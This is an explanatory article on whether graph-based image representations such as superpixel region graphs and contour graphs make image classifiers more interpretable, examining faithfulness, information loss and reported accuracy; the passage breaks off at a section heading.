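# Do Coarse Structural Representations Make Image Classifiers More Interpretable? The Claim and Its Tests

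## What is a coarse structural representation, and what would make one interpretable?

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, for example labelling a scanned digit as a 6 or a photograph as a horse. Most take the image as a grid of pixels, with one brightness number per pixel, or three for a colour image. A coarse structural representation replaces that grid with a much smaller set of parts, such as patches of similar brightness or the lines and corners of an outline, and a record of which parts are connected. The classifier then uses only these parts and their connections.

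People build such classifiers partly because fewer units mean less computation and some designs learn from a handful of examples. Supporters often also claim that the decisions are easier to understand, because a person can look at the parts behind a decision and recognise them. Whether that is true depends on what the parts are, how the classifier combines them, and what one counts as an explanation.

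### One digit described three ways

A scan of a 6 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 rows of 28 pixels, so a pixel classifier starts from 784 numbers. No single number means much to a person, and few people would notice if one changed.

Grouping connected pixels of similar brightness turns the 784 pixels into about 75 groups, called superpixels. Barcelos, Belém and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation*, define this as dividing an image into homogeneous connected regions "such that unions of superpixels compose image objects". One superpixel is normally a fragment, such as a short length of pen stroke, and it takes several to make up the loop of the 6. Researchers have no settled list of what a good superpixel should be, though most want compact regions that follow the borders of objects. Regions that follow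 a border closely tend to be less compact, so it is hard to get both.

A graph is a set of nodes with edges that link some pairs of them. In a region graph, each superpixel is a node, and an edge joins two regions that are near or similar. Papers define "near" differently. *Superpixel Image Classification with Graph Attention Networks* (2020) links only regions that touch, while *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (2020) links each region to its eight nearest and represents each digit with 40 to 75 nodes. Every node carries features, which are numbers describing its region, usually its average brightness and often its position. The classifier never receives anything the features omit, such as the variation in brightness inside a region.

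A contour graph is even coarser. Lapin, Bokhan and Parzhyn (2025), in *Few-Shot Learning of a Graph-Based Neural Network Model Without Backpropagation*, thin the pen stroke to a skeleton and record its end points, corners, crossings and line segments. Segments are also nodes, so each can have its own length and direction. For the class "6", they merge five or six examples, with slightly altered copies, into one stored graph of ten nodes: a start point, three corners, the crossing where the loop closes, and five line segments. With rough coordinates attached, a person could sketch a passable 6 from that list, but not from ten pixel values.

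### One round of message passing

The usual classifier for a region graph is a graph neural network, or GNN. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes the steps that nearly all GNNs share. In each round, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours. The network combines those messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or an average, and computes the node's new value from its old value and the combined message. After the last round, a readout step pools the values of all the nodes, and a final layer turns the pooled value into a score for each class.

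Three nodes are enough to see it work. Let A, B and C be superpixels in a row at the edge of the pen stroke, where bright ink gives way to black background. Their average brightness is 0.8, 0.6 and 0. A touches B and B touches C, but A does not touch C. Let the rule be:

new value = ½ × old value + ½ × average of the neighbours' old values

For B, the neighbours average (0.8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.4, so its new value is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The same rule gives the rest:

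| Node | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ink) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B (edge of the stroke) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If the readout is a plain average, the value for the whole graph is 0.5 after either round. A real GNN stores a list of numbers at each node, and training sets the weights, which are fixed at one half in this example.

In the row for C, the patch is black, yet its value after two rounds is 0.4. Of that, 0.3 came from B and 0.1 came from A, which C does not touch. Bahi's general rule is that a network with L rounds gives each node information from at most L steps away. So if a method later highlights C as important, it marks empty background, even though C's value came from ink in nearby patches.

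Some classifiers in this family are not GNNs. Lapin and colleagues compare the graph of a new image with each stored graph and choose the class with the smallest graph edit distance.

### Where the idea comes from

The contour graph belongs to an old tradition, structural pattern recognition, which describes an object by its parts and their relations instead of by a list of measurements. Sanfeliu and Fu published a distance measure for graphs with labelled parts in 1983, and Lapin and colleagues cite it as a basis for their own matching. Parzhyn, Schwarzmann and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of structural attractors in neuromorphic systems*, place their follow-up work in the same tradition but criticize how that tradition developed. Their example is a 2008 system by Xiao and others that built a tree of image regions, then reduced the tree to eight numbers and passed them to an ordinary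 statistical classifier. The system scored 94% on faces with ten training examples per class, but it used the structure only as a source of features, and different structures could produce nearly the same eight numbers.

Superpixels have a separate origin. In *Learning a Classification Model for Segmentation*, Ren and Malik (2003) first cut an image into superpixels, then trained a classifier to judge which groupings looked like those that people draw. The survey in *LIBSVX* (2015) credits them with the term and gives two reasons for the method: pixels are an artifact of how a camera samples a scene, and there are too many of them for elaborate models to handle. Neither reason concerns explaining a classifier's decision. On his web page *Superpixel*, Ren reports that 200 superpixels recover about 90% of the boundaries in an image to within two pixels, which is a good result for segmentation.

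Researchers later combined superpixels with neural networks, first in 2005 and then with modern GNNs in 2017, according to Avelar, Tavares and Lamb (2026) in *Is an Image Also Worth 16x16=256 Superpixels?*. *Graph-Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2022) traces the 75-superpixel version of MNIST to Monti and colleagues, also in 2017. The approach has stayed niche. Bahi finds that most vision systems rely mainly on a convolutional network or a transformer, both of which work on regular grids or patches, and add a graph as a refinement.

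The case for coarse units has grown. Xia, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-based Representation for Image based on Granular-ball*, list "understandability", along with efficiency and robustness, as a reason to use them instead of pixels.

### Plausible and faithful

"Understandable" conflates two qualities, and an explanation can have one without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls them plausibility and faithfulness. The paper is about language processing, but the distinction applies equally well to images. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for a highlighted image means how well it matches what people would point to. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the classifier used.

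Suppose a laboratory scanned all its 6s on one machine, and dirt on the glass left a faint speck in the lower left corner of every one. A classifier trained on these scans learns to answer "6" whenever the speck is present. It then answers "6" for a 7 that has the speck, and its answer for a perfect 6 changes when the speck is removed.

A classifier might correctly label an image of a 6 by relying on one dull superpixel in the corner. An explanation that highlights the loop of the 6 would then be plausible but unfaithful, since people would accept it even though the classifier didn't rely on the loop. Highlighting the corner superpixel would be faithful, but it would seem implausible because no human would have picked it. Anyone who has to repair the classifier needs the faithful explanation, even though it looks wrong.

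Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this sort of case that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they already knew how the model worked they would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help users do better at their task does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though every explanation would be nonsense. Where the stakes are high, as when a judge reads a prediction about reoffending, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

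Plausibility also depends on the user's knowledge and biases, according to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022). Graph researchers often use a substitute that is easier to score, which is how well an explanation agrees with a known pattern planted in the dataset. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) does this on two artificial datasets. Its own model scored 0.99 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Two rival models, also built to be interpretable, scored between 0.45 and 0.71, so designing a model to be interpretable evidently does not guarantee plausible highlights.

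Faithfulness has no such direct score, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare it with the explanation. Researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls their validity an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would also ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which kinds of input, rather than whether it is faithful, since any explanation simplifies and so will misdescribe the model on some inputs.

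### The argument and its three parts

Xia and colleagues give the most direct version of the argument for coarse units. People cannot make out differences between single pixels, they write, so people cannot follow a decision made from pixels. People attend to content with some structure. A model should therefore work from structural blocks. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the case looks like this:

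1. The units are few, and each one means something to a person.
2. The classifier receives these units and the links between them, and nothing else.
3. Therefore, highlighting some of the units tells a person what the classifier used.

The first premise suits contour graphs much better than region graphs, because corners and crossings have names but superpixels usually don't, and 75 superpixels are too many for a short list.

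The second premise is the strong one because it holds by construction, and it limits what information a classifier can use. For example, a classifier that receives only the average brightness of each region cannot use the fine texture inside a region, which a pixel classifier can.

But this conclusion does not follow, because knowing that the classifier had 75 units available does not tell us which ones it used. If the scans with the dirty glass are converted into region graphs and the speck survives as its own superpixel, the classifier can rely on it as before. An explanation that highlights the loop would then be as false as it was on the pixel grid. The explanation still has to identify the right units, and a coarse input does not ensure that it will. Jacovi and Goldberg warn about this step, because "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any explanation added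 afterwards.

It helps, then, to break the claim into parts that researchers can test one at a time:

- The units are readable. A person can recognise what a highlighted unit is.
- The highlighted units were used. The prediction depended on them.
- Nothing important was left out. The rest of the graph, called the complement, did not drive the prediction as well.

The last two parts together make up faithfulness as GNN researchers define it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) says a faithful explanation contains "all and only the elements responsible for the prediction". The explanation must therefore highlight only units the model used and leave none of them out. Researchers test this by disturbing either the highlighted part or the rest and recording whether the prediction changes.

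Any one of the three can fail while the other two hold. Twenty grey fragments scattered over the image might be the complete and exact basis of a decision, yet make no sense to a person. Highlighting the whole 6 leaves out no ink and is easy to read, but if only the loop mattered, much of the highlighted area played no part in the decision. Highlighting only the loop may correctly show something the classifier used, but miss that the decision also depended on the upper right of the image being empty, because a second closed loop there would have made the digit an 8. A method could highlight that empty area in a region graph, which has background nodes, but not in a contour graph, which has nodes only for strokes that were drawn.

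### More interpretable than what?

Calling a representation "more interpretable" compares it with another, but papers that make the claim often present evidence for only one of the two. Xia and colleagues base their claim on a single figure, which marks the image regions that received high attention scores, the weights their network assigns to nodes. The marked regions lie mostly on the animal in correct decisions and mostly on the background in wrong ones. This is encouraging, but a pixel network's heat maps might well have followed the same pattern. Xia and colleagues trained two well-known pixel networks, ResNet and DenseNet, on the same kind of images to compare accuracy, but they show no heat maps from either. Lapin and colleagues claim "100% transparency" for their contour method and a complete loss of explainability for a pixel network, but they measure neither.

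A fair test would give both classifiers the same task and ask the same three questions about each. It would also include a simple baseline that computes an ordinary pixel network's heat map and adds up the scores within each superpixel. This makes the highlighted units just as readable without changing the classifier's input. If the baseline does as well on the other two questions, the explanation's quality can't be attributed to the coarse input.

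The comparison should also include accuracy, though high accuracy is easy to reach on digits. *Graph-Coupled Oscillator Networks* reports 98.9% on the 75-superpixel digits, and *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* includes them as a sanity check on which most GNNs should come close to 100%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best result from Xia and colleagues is about 76%. Bahi advises every field that uses GNNs to establish a strong baseline without the graph before claiming that the graph helped. He adds that when researchers construct a graph themselves, as they must with an image, its quality "must be argued rather than assumed".

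## How is an image turned into a graph, and what is lost?

Turning an image into a graph requires choosing its nodes and edges, and the classifier cannot recover the information discarded by that choice. Region graphs are usually built with SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), an algorithm that Achanta and colleagues published in 2012, which divides the image into irregular patches. Some newer work uses rectangles or squares instead. Contour graphs need a different procedure, which reduces the image to thin lines.

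### SLIC: grouping pixels by colour and position

The user picks a target number of regions, k. For an image of N pixels, SLIC places k centres on a regular grid with spacing

S = √(N/k)

An MNIST digit has N = 784 pixels. With k = 75, S is √(784/75), or about 3.2 pixels, so each centre starts with a cell of roughly ten pixels. SLIC then compares every pixel with the centres near it and gives the pixel to the centre with the smallest distance D:

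D = √(d_c² + m² × (d_s/S)²)

Here d_c is the difference in colour (or brightness, for a grey image), d_s is the distance in pixels, and m sets how much position counts. After each pass, SLIC moves every centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, then repeats the comparison, usually about ten times. A clean-up step attaches stray fragments to a neighbouring region so that every region is connected.

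Suppose an ink pixel has brightness 90 on a scale of 100. It lies one pixel from a dark centre of brightness 20 and three pixels from a bright centre of brightness 85. With m = 10, its distance is about 70 to the dark centre and 11 to the bright one, so it joins the bright region. With m = 100, the distances are about 77 and 93, so it joins the dark region. A high m makes regions compact but lets ink and background mix.

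SLIC doesn't always return the number of regions the user asked for. *Superpixel Image Classification with Graph Attention Networks* set a target of 75 and notes that the graphs may have more or fewer nodes. The totals in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* imply an average of about 71 regions per digit, with 11 pixels in each. For the 32-by-32-pixel photographs in CIFAR-10, they imply about 118 regions, with fewer than nine pixels in each. A "coarse" unit in a CIFAR-10 photograph is therefore about three pixels across, too small to show an ear or a wheel.

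The next choice is what each node stores. According to *Two-level domain-decomposition AdaGrad method for scalable training of graph neural networks* (2026), each node in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 graphs stores the average red, green and blue of its region and the two coordinates of its centre. This reduces a photograph from 3,072 numbers to about 590.

Averaging loses the most information. If a thin white line crosses three pixels of a black ten-pixel region, the region's average brightness is 30%, the same as that of an evenly grey patch. Fur and carpet of the same average colour also become identical. *On Preserving Geometrical Invariance for Superpixel Image Classification using Graph Transformer* (Balaji, Mohanty and Anil, 2026) stores nine numbers per node, adding the variance of each colour channel and the region's size. The variance shows that a region is uneven, but not whether it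 has stripes or spots. With or without these additions, the graph keeps each region's position and average colour, and the rough layout of the image.

The last choice is which regions to join with edges. A line in the drawn graph means contact if edges join only regions that touch, but it may cross the gap between two strokes if each region is linked to its eight nearest neighbours. Balaji and colleagues got 80.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with touching regions and 75.4% with nearest neighbours. However, they followed the benchmark's whole recipe to build the nearest-neighbour graphs, so differences other than the edges may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

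### Rectangles that grow from smooth areas

Xia and colleagues, who argued for structural blocks over pixels, build their blocks by a different rule, which they call granular-ball computing. The "balls" are rectangles when the data is an image. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Smooth the image and compute the gradient at every pixel, which is how sharply the brightness changes there.
2. Take the unvisited pixel with the smallest gradient as the centre of a new rectangle.
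3. Extend the rectangle one pixel at a time, horizontally and vertically. After each extension, compute its purity, the share of its pixels whose brightness is close to that of the centre.
4. Stop extending in a direction once the purity falls too low or the brightness varies too much.
5. Mark the covered pixels as visited and return to step 2, until no unvisited pixel remains.

A 7-by-5-pixel rectangle with two stray pixels has a purity of 33/35, or 0.94. The required purity rises by half a percent with every extension, so a large rectangle has to be more uniform than a small one.

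A rectangle in the black background of a digit grows large because it can keep extending. Near the ink, rectangles stay small because the next row or column would add pixels of the wrong brightness. Rectangles may overlap, and an edge joins any two that do.

Each node stores ten numbers, including its position, size, and average, highest and lowest brightness. A thin bright line inside a dark rectangle therefore shows up in the highest brightness, though it would be lost in an average alone. The classifier still has no information about where in the rectangle the line ran. Curved and slanted boundaries also lose detail, because rectangles can only follow them in steps.

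This is a problem if the blocks are meant to be readable. The largest blocks, which are the easiest to see, are mostly blank background, and the outline that makes a 6 recognisable is split among the smallest ones.

A related group, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), has since moved to squares in *Square Superpixel Generation and Representation Learning via Granular Ball Computing*. They lay a grid over the image, score each square for purity, keep the purest ones whole and split the rest. Every MNIST digit gets 25 large squares and 96 small ones. Those counts fit a grid of 49 squares in which 25 stay whole and the other 24 each split into four. The fixed count lets a graphics processor handle all images the same way, but a square that is not very uniform can stay whole because it ranks high in its image.

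The squares also differ in what they store. For CIFAR-10, each square's features come from a ResNet, a convolutional network that runs on the pixels. The network computes each feature from a receptive field, an area of the image that can extend well beyond the square. The classifier therefore receives more than a few simple facts about each square, and highlighting a square no longer marks all the pixels that influenced its features.

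### From pen stroke to contour graph

To build a contour graph, a program first binarises the image. Every pixel brighter than a fixed threshold becomes ink and every other pixel becomes background. This step removes all shading and any stroke too faint to pass the threshold.

Next, the program thins the ink to a skeleton. The standard method repeatedly strips away the outer layer of ink, without changing how the parts connect, until only a centre line remains. *Semi-Automatic Correction of 3D Tubular Structure Skeletons* (2026) uses this method for structures such as blood vessels and plant roots. Parzhyn and colleagues instead use Growing Neural Gas, which spreads linked points along the middle of the stroke.

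The program then marks the critical points. A point with one neighbour is an end point, and a point where three or more segments meet is a crossing. A corner is a point where the line changes direction by more than a set angle. Parzhyn and colleagues discard the points in between using the Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm, which drops a point if it lies close enough to the straight line between its neighbours. For example, given points at (0, 0), (5, 0.4) and (10, 0) and a tolerance of 1, the algorithm removes the middle point because it is 0.4 away from the line joining the other two.

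The same steps work outside digit recognition. *Feature-based morphological analysis of shape graph data* (2026) turns microscope images of astrocytes, a type of brain cell, into graphs of junctions and end points. It also deletes any disconnected piece smaller than 5% of the largest one, so it can discard a real but detached branch as noise.

A contour graph keeps the loops, ends and crossings of a figure, along with the position, length and direction of its segments. It loses stroke thickness, shading and texture. Lapin and colleagues call their model "blind" to anything except shape. The graph also loses curves, so a round bowl and a polygon with the same corners produce the same graph. Parzhyn and colleagues write that the loss of curves, together with distortions from thinning, significantly reduced their accuracy.

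The method is also brittle in a way that region graphs are not. Thinning preserves connections, but only those that remain after binarising. If a one-pixel gap opens in the loop of a 6, the graph loses the loop and gains a loose end. In a region graph, the same gap would only darken one node slightly.

Parzhyn and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding digits with broken contours from both training and testing. Their test set had 1,122 ones and 581 eights, while MNIST's standard test set has 1,135 and 974. If they drew from that set, they left out about 1% of the ones and 40% of the eights. The reported accuracy of 91.1% therefore applies only to digits with unbroken contours, and the exclusions seem to have affected eights, which have two loops, the most.

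### What the drawn graph does not show

The features stored at each node can matter more than how the nodes are connected. In Lapin and colleagues' work, one of the stored graphs for the digit 2 and the stored graph for 3 are both chains of seven nodes, with a start point, two corners, an end point and three line segments. The nodes are connected in the same way, so the 2 and the 3 differ only in their coordinates, angles and directions. Parzhyn and colleagues found the same problem with 0 and 6, whose graphs have ten nodes each, and concluded that the classes have to be separated by their features.

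*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* directly tests how much the edges in region graphs help by including a classifier that ignores them. This classifier runs the same small network on each superpixel separately, then pools the results. On MNIST superpixel graphs it scored 95.3%. A graph convolutional network (GCN), a basic GNN that gives all neighbours equal weight, uses the edges but scored 90.7%. The best GNN in that comparison scored 97.3%, so using the edges raised accuracy by at most two points.

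Because the nodes store their coordinates, a network can usually tell a 6 from a 7 without using the connections between strokes. Even if it processes one superpixel at a time, it can detect which ones are bright and in the lower left, and pooling then adds up how much of the image fits that description. A 6 has a lot of ink in the lower left, and a 7 usually has little.

The benchmark's MNIST results don't support its claim that the edge-free classifier does poorly on all datasets and that graph structure is therefore necessary. The same pattern appeared on photographs in 2026, when Balaji and colleagues got 70.4% on CIFAR-10 with an edge-free classifier and 60.5% with a GCN. Some stronger GNNs beat the edge-free classifier, and the best standard design reached 76.4%, so edges can help. But when Balaji and colleagues removed the coordinates from their own model, its accuracy fell from 80.2%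 to 74.5%.

Added features also help simple, rule-based classifiers. *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (2025) classifies MNIST superpixel graphs with logical rules instead of a neural network and reaches about 88% accuracy. Adding the coordinates of each node's nearest neighbour raised accuracy by about three points, and adding a count of each node's neighbours raised it by about five.

So a picture of a region graph with a highlighted chain of nodes can be misleading even if the nodes are the right ones. It suggests that the classifier followed a stroke, when it may only have measured how much ink was in each location. The edges are even less informative in Balaji and colleagues' model, because every layer also lets each region exchange information with every other region, whether or not an edge joins them.

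### Rotation

A drawback of coordinates is that they change when the image is rotated. A rotation-invariant classifier would give the same answer at any angle. That isn't always desirable, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9, but it would be useful for photographs taken at odd angles.

Balaji and colleagues tried to get this with principal component analysis. They subtract the average position μ from each region's centre c, find the direction v₁ in which the centres are most spread out and the direction v₂ at right angles to it, and store

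z = (v₁ · (c − μ), v₂ · (c − μ))

If the whole set of centres rotates, v₁ and v₂ rotate with it and z stays the same. Adding this rotation invariance lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 77.7%, so the main model omits it and keeps only the subtraction of the average, which handles shifts.

The invariance is also less complete than their proof suggests. The proof assumes that SLIC would cut a rotated image into the same regions, but SLIC starts from an upright grid. Each axis can also point either way, and the method always picks the direction towards positive y. After a half-turn, this rule picks the same axes as before, so every stored coordinate changes sign. Square photographs may pose a further problem because their regions fill the frame about evenly in all directions, so the direction of greatest spread depends on small differences in the segmentation.

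### Graphs inferred from the image

*Inferring the Graph Structure of Images for Graph Neural Networks* (Gowda, Shi and colleagues, 2025) infers edges from similarities within the image instead of fixing them by distance or contact. It compares every row of an image with shifted copies of the other rows and uses a clustering algorithm to select the pairs similar enough to link. It does the same for columns, then combines the two graphs into one whose nodes are single pixels.

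With a GCN, this graph scored 95.0% on MNIST against 27.7% for superpixels. The superpixel figure is suspiciously low, because the benchmark's GCN reached 90.7% on superpixel graphs of the same dataset. With a stronger network, GatedGCN, superpixels scored higher, at 98.7% against 94.4%. Gowda and colleagues suggest that this network may have been tuned for superpixels. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, their graph scored higher with all three networks they tried.

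The intermediate results suggest that the accuracy came mostly from the node features. With only pixel brightness at each node, the inferred graph scored 55.1% with the GCN. The same graph scored 95.0% once each node also carried a long list of numbers describing how the image's rows and columns relate to one another. This representation has 784 nodes with 784 numbers each, so it is not coarse. It may be a better input for some networks, but it is no shorter for a person to read than the original image.

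### The cost in accuracy

The table shows results from different training set-ups, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Representation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC regions, edges ignored | 95.3% | 56.3% | *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* |
| SLIC regions, best GNN in the benchmark | 97.3% | 67.3% | *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* |
| SLIC regions, later GNN | 98.9% | – | *Graph-Coupled Oscillator Networks* |
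| SLIC regions, nine features per node | – | 80.2% | Balaji and colleagues |
| Granular-ball rectangles | 98.8% | 76.0% | Xia and colleagues |
| Squares with convolutional features | 99.4% | 93.5% | Xia and colleagues |
| Contour graphs, clean digits only | 91.1% | – | Parzhyn and colleagues |

Region graphs lose very little on digits, because a digit is defined almost entirely by its shape, and 70 patches with coordinates are enough to convey that. Contour graphs do worse, but Parzhyn and colleagues built their classifier from only 85 original images, while the benchmark trains on 55,000. Their classifier also matches graphs instead of training a network. Because of these differences, the gap doesn't measure how much information is lost by reducing a digit to its contour.

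On photographs, the loss of accuracy is large. Pixel networks passed 99% on CIFAR-10 around 2020, helped by pretraining on much larger image collections, while region graphs with simple features have reached about 80%. Some of that gap comes from model size and training, because the benchmark limits its networks to about 100,000 parameters and Xia and colleagues used even fewer for most of theirs. The rest is probably because averaging removes texture and fine detail that help to distinguish a cat from a dog.

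Adding shape back has helped little. ShapeGNN, an earlier model that also encodes the outline of each superpixel, scored 80.18% when Balaji and colleagues ran it, compared with 80.19% for their own model, which doesn't encode outlines. When they replaced their model's usual encoding of graph structure with seven standard shape measurements, accuracy dropped slightly.

The 93.5% for squares is the exception, and the ResNet features probably explain it. Ordinary ResNets of 20 and 32 layers, the depths Xia and colleagues use in their two larger models, score a little over 91% and 92% on CIFAR-10 by themselves. Xia and colleagues don't report what their own ResNets score without the squares and the graph. The result shows that one can put a graph on top of a good pixel network without ruining its accuracy, but it is little evidence of how much a classifier can do with coarse units alone.

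The same 2026 paper includes one controlled test of coarsening, on object detection. The researchers took a detector that divides an image into 400 units and cut the number to 200, keeping the rest of the set-up the same. Average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and locates objects, fell from 53.1 to 52.3. The score for large objects barely changed, from 70.0 to 69.8, while the score for medium-sized objects fell from 58.0 to 56.3. The overall score can therefore understate the loss for smaller objects.

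### Was "understandability" measured?

Xia and colleagues illustrated interpretability with a figure of attention scores on animal photographs, but did not measure it. To make the figure, they added an attention mechanism to the network's last layer and marked several regions with high scores. They conclude from this that the network's decisions are "highly understandable".

They illustrate where the marked regions fall but don't count how often they fall on the animal. Computing the share of marked area that falls on the animal for every test image would have measured plausibility. They also didn't ask anyone to interpret the marked regions, and they didn't remove those regions to see whether the prediction changed. Removing them is more important because the scores come from the last layer, where a high score on a patch of the animal's back may reflect information from neighbouring patches.

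Later work from the same research programme hasn't filled the gap. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Granular-Ball Computing* that people see the overall structure of a scene before its details, and that a method which works from coarse to fine is therefore inherently interpretable. This analogy with human vision doesn't establish what a trained classifier relied on. The 2026 paper on squares names limited interpretability as a problem with current systems, but tests accuracy, image–text retrieval and object detection instead.

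Goyal and Steiner (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks for Image Classification and Reinforcement Learning using Graph representations*, made a similar claim on similar evidence, concluding that superpixels give a "much more interpretable classifier". They computed how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each superpixel and drew the more influential superpixels as larger dots. In four pictures, the large dots fall on the tires of a car, the torso of a deer, the wings of a bird and the foreground of a fourth image. These pictures look convincing even though their best superpixel classifier was right on only 21% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% for guessing and 54% for their small pixel network.

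## Does a classifier that matches contour graphs explain itself?

Goyal and Steiner had to run an extra calculation on a finished network to find out which superpixels mattered. A classifier that matches contour graphs shouldn't need one, because it classifies a new drawing by computing which changes would turn that drawing into a stored one. Lapin and colleagues built such a system in December 2025, and their claim that it is fully transparent is partly right.

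### Merging examples into a stored graph

The system's graphs alternate between points, such as corners and crossings, and line segments. One point in each graph is the start point, the agreed place to begin tracing the figure. Every node has a position on a scale from −1 to 1.

To learn a class, the program merges five or six examples into one concept graph. The first example serves as a draft, and each further example changes it as follows:

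1. Line up the start points of the draft and the new example.
2. Delete any loose end that has no close counterpart, along with its branch, and merge crossings that represent the same feature.
3. Compare the routes between matching points. If one route has extra nodes, keep the shorter route.
4. Replace each measurement with a range from the lowest value to the highest, and drop any category on which the examples disagree, such as "runs left".

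Lapin and colleagues illustrate this with a concept graph for the digit 3, merged from three examples. One of its nodes can lie anywhere from −0.7 to 0.2 horizontally, almost half the width of the image. The graph also gives a 3 two to four loose ends, with an average of 2.67. They present this range as a transparent boundary, and it is easy to read. But a 3 has two ends. The average implies that two of the examples had two ends and the third had four, probably because of stray branches, so part of the rule describes a flaw in one example.

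### Graph edit distance

The program compares a new graph with each concept graph by graph edit distance, the lowest total penalty for a set of edits that turns one graph into the other. An edit deletes, inserts or substitutes a node or an edge. The *graph_edit_distance* function in NetworkX, a Python graph library, by default assigns a penalty of 1 to each deletion or insertion and 0 to each substitution.

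The concept graph for 7 is a chain of five nodes and four edges:

start – top stroke – corner – diagonal – end

One of the concept graphs for 1 is a chain of three nodes and two edges:

start – stroke – end

One way to turn the 7 into the 1 is to remove the top stroke and the corner:

- Delete three edges: start to top stroke, top stroke to corner, and corner to diagonal.
- Delete two nodes: the top stroke and the corner.
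- Insert one edge, from the start to the diagonal.

At a cost of 1 each, these six edits cost 6. But the default costs let a corner match a start point, which reduces the distance to 4. Deleting the start, the top stroke and their two edges leaves the corner, the diagonal and the end, which already form a chain of three. The distance is 6 only if a start point has to match a start point. The two edit paths also give different explanations of how the digits differ. In the first, a 7 is a 1 with a bend in it, and in the second, it is a 1 with a bar on top.

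Lapin and colleagues set their own edit costs. Substituting a node costs nothing if its measurements fall within the stored ranges. In an example from the journal version of the paper, a line of length 5.5 matches a stored range of 4 to 7 at no cost. Outside the range, the cost grows with the distance to the nearest boundary. A line can never replace a point. Edge edits have low costs, so a missing connection counts for less than a missing node.

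The class with the smallest distance wins. If two classes tie, the program picks the one whose graph has more nodes and edges.

### Results on six digits

Lapin and colleagues tested the digits 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9, using two concept graphs each for 1 and 2 to cover different ways of writing them. Of the 5,467 test images, ten failed because their skeletons broke into separate pieces. The system classified 82.35% of the rest correctly, or 82.2% of all the images if the failures count as errors. It took about 3.5 seconds per image.

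Recall, the share of a digit's images that the system recognised, was 96% for 1 but only 60% for 2. The system read 152 twos as threes and 118 sevens as ones. Lapin and colleagues attribute the low recall on 2 to ranges that were too rigid because they came from so few examples.

### What the edit path guarantees

The edit path accounts for every node in both graphs, because the program has to match, delete or insert each one. The edit costs add up to the distance, and the distances determine the class. Anyone with the paths to all eight concept graphs could add up the costs and get the same answer as the program. A heat map of a pixel network doesn't guarantee that a reader can reproduce its answer this way. Once the program has the graph, the explanation uses readable units and includes everything that entered the calculation and nothing else.

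An explanation needs the path to at least the runner-up graph as well as the path to the winner, because a 7 wins by having a smaller distance than the others. In their 2026 follow-up with all ten digits, Parzhyn and colleagues say that their classifier returns a complete local explanation with each prediction. They list the name of the winning concept, a likelihood value and complexity values, but a user couldn't learn from these which corner was out of place.

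They do work through one error in the detail that a user would need. The system read a 2 as a 7. All five nodes of the concept graph for 7 found a match within their ranges, for a similarity score of 0.83. The concept graph for 2 scored only 0.73, because three measurements fell outside its ranges:

| Part of the drawing | Measurement | Value | Stored range for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start point | Distance from the centre | 0.558 | 0.69 to 1.00 |
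| Corner | Horizontal position | 0.200 | −0.70 to 0.10 |
| Horizontal line | Length relative to the longest line | 0.306 | 0.43 to 1.00 |

This is a much better explanation than a highlighted region, because a developer can see from it exactly which ranges to reconsider, and anyone can test it by widening those ranges and running the image again. It is a little awkward for a theory about structure, though, since all three misses concern position or length and none concerns how the strokes connect.

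### Where the transparency stops

Finding the exact graph edit distance can take impractically long on larger graphs, so Lapin and colleagues stop any comparison that reaches 60 seconds and use the best path found so far. As with the six-edit path from 7 to 1, that path may not be the best one possible. The program still used the path it reports, but it might have chosen another class if it had searched for longer. This was probably rare, because if the program handles one image at a time, an average of 3.5 seconds per image means that at most about 6% of images can have taken a full minute.

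Parzhyn and colleagues allow only five seconds per comparison and report that the estimate settles near the optimum in more than 99% of them. Each image needs 13 comparisons, so the remaining comparisons, less than 1%, could affect up to 13% of images, though they would change the answer only where the scores are close.

A bigger gap is that the explanation starts from the graph, not from the image the user has. If thinning the strokes removes a corner, the edit path will correctly describe how the wrong drawing was matched. Parzhyn and colleagues found that in some of the images misclassified as 7, the correct concept never became active because the image had lost key points before matching began. A user who saw only the edit path would attribute the error to the matching.

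The concept graphs also depend on choices that the edit path doesn't show. In the December system, the order in which the program merges the examples affects the result, so a corner may be in the graph for 3 partly because of which example came first. Parzhyn and colleagues report that changing the order didn't change their concept graphs. But they picked the training examples by hand, including the nine sevens used to build the graph that the classifier chose too often.

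Neither paper tests whether removing part of the input changes the prediction. This test would be useful even though the whole calculation is open to inspection, because a node can match well without affecting the prediction if it matches the runner-up equally well. Deleting nodes one at a time would separate the few that determined the prediction from those that only appear in the path.

### Do the errors show that it reasons about shape?

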